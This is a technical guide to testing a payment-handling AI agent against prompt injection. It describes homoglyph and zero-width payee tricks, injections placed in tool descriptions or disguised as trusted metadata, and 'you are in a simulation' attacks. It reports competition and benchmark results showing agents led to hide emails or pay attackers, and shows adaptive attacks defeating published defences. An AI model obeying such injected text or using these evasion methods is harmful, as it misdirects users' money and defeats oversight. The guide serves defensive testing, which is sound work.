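| Same meaning, different symbols | "Norvik" with a Cyrillic "о" | "Norvik" with a zero-width space | "Norvik" in ordinary letters | The same payee each time, or a question to the employee |
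| Same symbols, different meaning | Total of "1.250" euros, with a note that a comma marks decimals | Total of "1.250" euros, with a note that a point marks decimals | Total of "1250" euros | €1,250, then €1.25, then €1,250, or a question |

Both rows are necessary. An assistant that always pays €1,250 would get the German-style invoice right without having understood the note.

Over $n$ cases, let $b$ be the number in which the assistant fails only with the suspect feature, and $c$ the number in which it fails only with the control. The effect of the feature is

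$$\frac{b - c}{n}$$

Suppose $b$ is 12 and $c$ is 2 in 100 cases, so the feature adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate. If the feature made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. The emoticon study had no such control.

The same method can test the effect of where text enters. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) put identical malicious text in either a tool's result or its description and changed nothing else. Gemini-3-Flash carried out the attacker's goal in 8.8% of cases when the text was in the result and 74.6% when it was in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%.

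Among 13 models, 35 of the 78 pairs changed order between the two tests. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half of the pairs, so a model's rank in one test poorly predicted its rank in the other. For most models, though, testing only tool results missed little risk. The median shortfall was 1.4 percentage points, while the average was 9.1, mostly because of two models.

### Scoring the understanding, the call and the effect

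For each run, the developer should record the model's stated understanding, the call it issued and the call's effect. To get the stated understanding, the test software can copy the conversation just before the payment call and prompt the copy to list the payee, account and amount for that call. Using a copy keeps the question from influencing the run under test. The software can read the call from the log and the effect from the simulated bank's records.

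| Understanding | Call | Effect | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The input: characters, extracted text or the boundaries between records |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The step from understanding to action; code should supply or check the arguments |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The executor and its data: a second parser, loose name matching or an altered payee record |
| Right or wrong | Wrong | None | The checker stopped the call, but the model still failed |
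| Wrong | Right | Right | Luck, or a value that code supplied; repeat the test with other values |

When the agent misunderstands an invoice, the exact text that the model received helps locate the error. If that text differs from the invoice on the screen, the extractor caused the error, and if it matches, the model misread it. A failure that also occurs with the control probably wasn't caused by the attack.

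The planning experiments showed that the model's own account is the least reliable of the three records. An attack with several steps, like the name-collision test in MCP Security Bench, needs a score for each step.

### AgentDojo and what it leaves out

Many papers on agent defences report results on the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). The original version paired 97 user tasks in four simulated environments with attackers' goals to make 629 security cases, and the benchmark has since grown to 949 cases.

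After each run, fixed code inspects the state of the environment, such as whether money has moved. The researchers avoided using a model as judge because an injection that misleads the agent might mislead the judge too. They report three rates:

- Benign utility is the benign completion rate, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
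- Targeted attack success is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An agent can have a low attack success rate simply because it is incompetent. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even after accepting it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control, in which AgentDojo gives the agent the attacker's task as if the user had asked for it. If the agent fails then too, its failure under attack is little evidence that it is secure.

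AgentDojo omits much of what a test of decoupling attacks needs. Its standard attacks are plainly worded instructions, so Choi and colleagues had to add their own cases of false data. The instructions appear only in tool results, not in tool descriptions. The tools are Python functions that handle text, so a run involves no PDF extractor, misleading font or shell that could interpret the text differently. The final state also doesn't show which component misread what.

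In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) also found faults in the scoring. Some injections overwrite information that the agent needs, such as the amount on a bill, which makes the user's task impossible. Under one check, an agent fails if it sends an extra message along with the right one. This is partly deliberate, because an extra message can be a harmful side effect. After the researchers' corrections, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

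They found a larger fault in another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, which added the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them. When the agent could choose freely, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition with several AI developers and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Participants made 271,588 distinct attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

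The 41 scenarios covered office-style tools, coding and control of a computer screen. The harmful action was always close to the agent's real work. In one scenario, an agent sorting email had to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user would miss it. The agent's reply also usually had to show no trace of the attack. Code checked the action, and a model scored the reply.

Attack success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures understate how often the models took the harmful action. Gemini took it in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the reply. For Opus, 23.7% passed, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

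The rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 responses. Of those submissions, 12.8% succeeded. Results can also be counted by scenario, and at least one attack succeeded against Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios.

To test whether attacks transfer between models, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had originally worked on Opus succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the others. None of those that had originally worked on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, succeeded on Opus. One family of attacks, in which the agent was told it was in a simulation, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A developer can therefore learn more from attacks that have worked on a strong model than from a large collection that has worked on weak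 ones.

The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. The organisers also asked for the providers' filters to be off. Each attempt ran only once, and attacks often failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses in a real company. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by the American institute CAISI, concludes that security evaluations have to keep adapting.

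All 13 models now have successors, and nobody seems to have published an independent repeat on the newest ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. However, OpenAI had trained that model on GPT-Red's attacks, and the accounts assistant mostly faces indirect injections. In a replica of the competition with the older GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%, so a model that withstands human attackers may still fail against an automated one.

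### Three calculations

**No successes doesn't mean no risk.** Suppose an attack fails in all of 90 independent trials, the number in ShellPlan's test. The upper 95% limit is the success rate $p$ at which so many failures in a row would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{90} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/90} \approx 3.3\%$$

The usual two-sided 95% interval puts half of the 5% error at its lower end, so its upper limit is 4.0%. The developer needs 299 trials without a successful attack to bring the one-sided limit below 1%. Ninety runs of nearly the same invoice don't count as 90 independent trials, because one weakness could affect all of them or none.

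**Small rates add up.** If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

At the 0.05% success rate that OpenAI reports, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An attacker who learns from failures will do better, while an agent whose payment tool can't accept unapproved accounts may stop every attempt to send money to one.

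**A good detector can produce mostly false alarms.** The earlier example of a model judging payments had one fraud in 1,000. Suppose instead that a detector catches 95% of attacks, wrongly flags 1% of harmless calls, and one call in 10,000 is malicious. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.94\%$$

The detector is more useful where attacks are more common. If it checks only requests to change a supplier's bank account, and one in 100 of those is fraudulent, about half of its alarms will be correct.

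### Why fixed test sets overstate safety

A benchmark's attacks are already public when a developer builds a defence, but a real attacker can write new text to get around that defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tailored attacks to 12 published defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although attack success rates near zero had originally been reported for most of them. On AgentDojo, the attack success rate against two prompt-based defences rose from as low as 1% to over 95%.

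Nasr and colleagues allowed the attacker a large amount of computing power, but a method that uses much less also works. In *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote an injection, received a count of how many times it succeeded and tried again, for six rounds. The model had no information about which defence it faced. The table gives results for agents built on GPT-4o-mini.

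| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | A classifier screens tool results | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | A model removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | A classifier screens tool results | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | The user's request limits the tool calls, and a model looks for conflicting instructions | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one against some weak defences because it never reuses a known injection. A tester should run both and report the higher success rate, along with the rate without any defence. The fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, so any defence would have looked effective on that model.

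Attack success also depends on how much the user's request specifies. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the request specified everything and 54.2% when it left the choice of action to the text the agent read, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. A test set for the accounts assistant therefore needs open-ended requests like "Deal with today's email" as well as specific ones like "Pay Norvik's October invoice".

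Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried attacks closer to decoupling, which disguised the injection as trusted metadata. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, these raised the total success rate against PromptArmor, a defence that uses a model to find and remove injections, from 8% to 72%. The researchers' own defence, in which a model rewrites each tool result, stopped every fixed attack, but disguised and adaptive attacks together succeeded against it 30% of the time. The "perfect security" in their summary therefore applies only to the fixed tests.

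### Ordinary work and repeat tests

An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, so the developer should report the benign completion rate alongside the attack success rate, both with and without the defence. In another test by Bhagwatkar and colleagues, a detector stopped every attack on a customer-service-style benchmark, but the agent completed only 6.9% of ordinary tasks, down from 51.7%. The developer should also count unnecessary questions to employees as well as failed payments.

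The results apply only to the configuration the developer tested. After changing the model or a setting, the developer needs to repeat the full test. For example, successful attacks from the competition worked on Kimi K2 30% of the time with its reasoning on and 35% with it off. A new tool adds a description and results, either of which can contain an attacker's text. A new parser or PDF extractor can change what the model receives even if nothing else changes.

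Old attacks are worth keeping to catch faults that return after an update. Each round of testing also needs some new attacks, because developers will have patched the agent against the old ones.

### Acceptance checklist

The developer can put the assistant into use when all of these are true:

- The test copy used the same model, settings, prompts, tools, parsers and policies as the live assistant will.
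- Every place where outside text can enter has matched pairs and a control, including tool descriptions and supplier records.
- The logs record the understanding, the call and the effect separately, and the developer has traced each failure to a component.
- No test caused a wrong payment, and there were enough independent trials to meet a limit that the company set beforehand.
- Testers wrote new attacks against the installed defences, and the report gives the highest success rate they reached.
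- The benign completion rate meets the company's target with all defences on.
- Staff have time to review the number of alarms that the company expects each day.
- A named person will repeat the tests after any change to the model, tools or parsers.
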